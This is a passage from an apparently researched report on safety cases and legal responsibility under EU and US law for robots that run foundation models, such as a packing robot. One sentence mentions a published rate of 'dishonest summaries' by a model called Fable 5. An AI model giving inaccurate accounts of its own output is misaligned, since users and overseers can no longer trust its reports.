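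This arrangement makes integrators depend on the assessor's judgement. They already do so when they buy a certified sensor, but assessors have far less experience with foundation models.

Liability may discourage developers more than secrecy does. After an accident, an injured worker's lawyer could point to the failure rate in the manual as proof that the developer knew of the danger. A cautious legal department might prefer to exclude every use near people, much as NVIDIA did with its warning for GR00T N1 2B.

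A safety manual creates legal risk for the developer because it promises customers that they can rely on its contents. A precise manual can also protect the developer, because it records that the planner was never supposed to detect people and that the integrator had to install a protective stop. Developers already publish unflattering figures, such as Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries, but they don't promise that customers can rely on them. They may not make that promise until large customers insist or the law requires it.

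### Whether safety cases suit fast-changing models

Some critics doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Greenblatt, for example, thinks they make developers reason worse and would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defends safety cases in general but criticises those for frontier AI. Researchers usually write these for deployment, when the model is already finished, and argue that it is safe because tests have revealed no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers also test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but they consider an aircraft safe mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development.

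In established industries, engineers begin a safety case with the first design decisions and revise it as they learn more, until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues argue that this answers much of the criticism, since a company that keeps its safety case up to date has to collect evidence continually. It also answers the complaint that models change too quickly. A safety case that nobody revises is of little use for any system, and a rapidly changing system needs more frequent revisions.

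This is partly persuasive, but frequent revision is practical only if most of the old evidence still applies, as it did for the controller with 40 modules. That is not the case for a new version of a planner, so the developer has to automate the tests or release fewer versions to customers who rely on the manual. For instance, it could support one version for robots for a year while updating its chatbot every month.

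Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals to split a frontier model's safety case into parts, such as a separate one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The same objection could apply to separating the planner from the robot. However, they also note that conventional safety cases analyse both components and complete systems. A separate document for the planner is not a problem if the integrator still examines the whole packing hall, including what happens when the planner, the protective stop and the staff all behave in ways their own documents allow.

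## Who answers for the claim in law

In the European Union, the company that sells a finished machine carries most of the legal responsibility for its safety. Suppose a European firm buys a wheeled base and a robot arm, fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to pack boxes, and sells the mobile robot under its own name. The firm is legally the robot's manufacturer, regardless of who trained the model.

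Several laws apply to this robot, and they take effect at different times:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2027 |
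| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

### Who assesses, documents and signs

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It requires the firm to assess the robot's risks, design it to meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, and compile technical documentation. The firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the robot's compliance, and applies the CE marking. The firm must keep the documents for at least ten years.

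Two parts of the documentation are hard to supply for an open-weight model. Authorities may request the source code or programming logic of safety software, and the regulation defines source code as understandable to humans. The firm can hand over the program that runs the model, but the weights do not fit that definition. If sensor data control the robot's safety-related operations, the firm must also describe, where appropriate, the data, development, testing and validation behind the system. It can do this for its own recordings but needs the help of the model's developer to describe the original training.

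The regulation does not use SILs. One of its essential requirements is that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Nobody can guarantee this for a learned people detector. If an objective cannot be met given the state of the art, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. That exception would be of little use to a firm that replaced a certified scanner with its model, since the scanner is evidence that the state of the art allows something better.

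### When an outside body must assess the robot

The firm can assess most robots itself. For certain products, it has to involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products under the regulation. These products include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. If the manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine instead of selling it separately, the notified body assesses only that system.

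The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning after deployment clearly qualifies, but most companies freeze their models after training. Intertek (2025) expects the term to cover more systems than many technologists assume. Intertek, an assessment company, stands to gain from a broad reading, but the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, offer some support for it. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2023), they justify outside assessment by the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which a frozen network can have.

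The recitals also support a narrow reading, because they exclude software that is incapable of learning or evolving and that somebody programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense either. The choice between the readings matters most for a detector built into the firm's own robot:

| Use of the model | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
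|---|---|---|
| Plans the packing while a certified scanner stops the robot | Firm assesses the robot itself | Firm assesses the robot itself |
| Frozen people detector built into the firm's own robot | Notified body assesses the detector | Firm assesses the robot itself |
| Frozen people detector sold separately | Notified body | Firm may assess it only if suitable harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
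| People detector that keeps learning | Notified body | Notified body |

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised European standard gains a legal presumption that its product complies. Without such a standard for learned detectors, both readings would require a company selling a detector separately to have it assessed by a notified body. It would be odd if the same frozen detector could avoid outside assessment only because the firm built it into a robot. The broad reading avoids this result and is the safer basis for planning, though the word "evolving" fits it poorly.

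Machine builders want an answer before they choose a design. The *Joint Industry Position Cybersecurity AI Related Provisions* argues that the assessment procedure can affect the choice of architecture, particularly where software is involved. It also complains that the standards for the regulation's cybersecurity requirements would arrive too late for manufacturers to adapt. IBF Solutions reports that, according to industry representatives, the meaning of the self-evolving category is still unsettled. It describes the chapters of the European Commission's guide to the regulation as drafts that may still change.

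The recitals allow a form of reuse that resembles a compliant item. A machine manufacturer does not need a new outside assessment just because it installs a separately sold safety component that a notified body has already assessed. It still has to assess the machine as a whole. A developer could therefore have a people detector assessed once and sell it to many robot manufacturers.

Such an approval would be hard to combine with frequent updates. An EU type-examination certificate, one form of approval for these products, is valid for at most five years. Its holder must report changes that may affect conformity, and the notified body must approve them as additions to the certificate. A developer that retrained its detector every month could need about 60 approvals in five years.

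### Arms and bases bought from other companies

The robot arm is often partly completed machinery, which is an assembly that cannot perform a specific application until somebody builds it into a machine. Its maker must meet the requirements relevant at that stage and supply assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, which lists the essential requirements the arm fulfils. The declaration also prohibits anyone from putting the arm into service until the manufacturer of the final machine has declared that machine compliant.

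This works much like the conditions in a safety manual. If the arm's maker declares that the arm meets the requirements for its control system, the firm can use that declaration in its own documentation. The firm still has to show that the arm, base, model and gripper are safe together. The firm has no automatic right to the arm's full technical file, which the maker keeps for the authorities. They can request relevant information from it.

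A robot that lacks only its application software may also count as complete if its manufacturer foresaw that software and included it in the assessment. A robot maker could therefore sell a complete robot for use with a named model and take responsibility for the combination. The maker would not have assessed any other model a customer installed.

The developer of an open-weight model usually has none of these duties. Weights are not an assembly, so they can hardly count as partly completed machinery. Software can be a safety component under the regulation only if its supplier designed or intended it for a safety function, but it can qualify even if a company supplies it free of charge in the course of business. NVIDIA did not intend GR00T N1 2B for functional safety, and its warning also helps to keep that model outside the definition. A developer that promised its model would detect people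 safely would take on far more legal duties.

### Updates after the sale

The owner of the packing hall becomes a manufacturer too if it makes a substantial modification, meaning a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and it must require certain new protective measures, such as a guard or protective device that needs changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable.

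Suppose the owner installs a new model that lifts heavier boxes, and the robot then needs another scanner and a modified safety controller. This is a substantial modification, so the owner must assess the affected machinery and sign a new declaration. If the new model only heads for the walkway more often and the existing guard remains adequate, the change may not count as substantial. In the earlier guard example, such an update made harm about 20 times more frequent. The legal test for a substantial modification is therefore a poor guide to when to repeat the safety tests.

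The firm can plan for updates when it first assesses the robot. It could specify which parts of the model may change, which tests each version must pass, and which limits on speed and load stay fixed. It must also make the robot identify its installed safety software, record changes to it, and keep a log of uploaded versions for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems that perform safety functions, data about safety-related decisions must remain available for a year. These records would help the firm show which model was running when somebody was hurt.

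### What the AI Act requires from model developers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, they must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the intended tasks, the technical means of integration, the format of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data where applicable. The annex does not require failure rates in a particular use, conditions for a safety claim, or test cases that an integrator could rerun.

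Even this duty may not help the firm. Article 53 exempts models from it if they are released under a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable ones. Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training content, but it need not be detailed enough to show that two detectors are independent. A robot policy such as GR00T may not count as a general-purpose model at all, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines focus on models that generate language, images or video.

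The firm is unlikely to become the provider of a general-purpose model by fine-tuning one. The same guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the original training took 9 × 10²³ operations, the fine-tuning would have to take more than 3 × 10²³ for the firm to become the provider. Training on a few thousand recordings from packing halls would normally need far less. The firm remains responsible for the robot whether or not it becomes the model's provider.

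Model developers disagree about how much they should commit to in advance. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes commitments to document models for companies that build on them. By signing, they did not accept responsibility for a robot's protective stop. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

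### What changed in 2026

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems would have given the firm a much stronger claim to information. Article 25 requires suppliers of models and other components to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information, technical access and help they will supply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps this duty and makes breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

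Under Article 25, a company also becomes the new provider of somebody else's AI system if it turns that system into a high-risk one, for example by substantially modifying it or changing its purpose. Under the amended text, the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

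The firm building the packing robot cannot rely on either provision. The same amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where only a few articles apply directly, and Article 25 is not one of them. The European Parliament and Council instead told the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law the Commission adopts under powers they have given it. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting, but it does not have to reflect Article 25.

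The firm may therefore have to prove more about the model's data and accuracy without gaining a right to obtain that evidence from the developer. By contrast, medical devices remain under the main AI Act rules. From August 2028, a manufacturer that used the same model in a high-risk medical device could demand a written agreement from the model's supplier, unless the Commission limits that duty because medical device law already offers equivalent protection.

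Machine builders had good reasons to want a single set of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), Germany, Siemens and the chip equipment maker ASML lobbied for the change. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, describes it as a short-notice amendment that long remained contentious. The Commission could have avoided duplicate assessments while keeping the duty to share information, because a supplier can hand over test results without a second assessment of the robot.

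Whether the new AI requirements apply to a robot still depends on the AI Act's definition of high-risk. Under that definition, the AI must be a safety component or the machine itself, and the product must require third-party assessment. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission would use only the AI Act's definition of a safety component for this purpose. This definition of a safety component includes AI whose failure endangers people, even if nobody gave it a safety function. The packing robot's planner might fit it, but would not normally trigger third-party assessment. For a frozen people detector, the answer could again depend on the meaning of "self-evolving".

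### Who pays when the robot injures someone

A CE marking does not protect the firm from claims for compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured worker must prove that the robot was defective and caused the injury, but not that the firm was careless.

The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the robot's manufacturer integrated it and it made the robot defective. If the model's developer and the firm are both liable, the worker can claim the full amount from either. A warning that customers use the model at their own risk does not remove the developer's liability to the worker. But the developer has a defence if the defect came from the robot's design, for instance because the firm used a planning model to detect people.

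The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that published a model for research would probably be exempt. The exemption is less clear for a chip company that gives away a robot model and sells the computers that run it. If the developer is exempt, the firm that installed the model is still liable for defects in it.

A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the worker has presented a plausible claim, and it can presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply. It can also ease the worker's burden of proof when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. The firm would then have to explain the robot's behaviour with whatever records it had. These rules help the worker after an accident, but they do not entitle the firm to the developer's test data while it is designing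 the robot.

### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the CE marking for industrial robots. The main robot safety standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is the national version of ISO 10218 and is voluntary unless a contract or a local rule makes it binding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no robot-specific standard. It enforces general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA can use a voluntary standard as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. The owner of the packing hall therefore answers to OSHA as the employer, while claims against the robot's manufacturer or the model's developer mostly fall under state product liability law. An American integrator has to obtain the developer's safety evidence almost entirely by contract.

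### Where the firm depends on a contract

The European firm has stronger rights against the maker of its robot arm than against the developer of the model:

| What the firm needs | Does EU law entitle it to this? |
|---|---|
| The requirements the arm fulfils, and instructions for installing it | Yes, if the arm is partly completed machinery |
| The arm's full test and development records | No, although authorities can request relevant information |
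| A general description of the model and its limits | Yes for a general-purpose model, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| The model's known failure modes, and access for testing | No for machinery, although Article 25 supports such claims for other high-risk products |
| Failure rates for packing boxes, with test cases and pass criteria | No specific right for machinery |
| Notice before the developer changes or withdraws the model | No general right for machinery |

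A contract could fill most of these gaps by binding both companies to the terms of a safety manual, such as fault reporting and notice of withdrawal. A large robot maker may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small firm that downloads free weights usually has only the licence, which it can accept or refuse.

The firm can test the weights itself, but it may also need evidence about the original training to justify a people detector. If the developer won't supply that evidence, the firm should not sign a declaration that depends on the detector. It could still sell the robot if it used the model for planning and a certified scanner for the protective stop.
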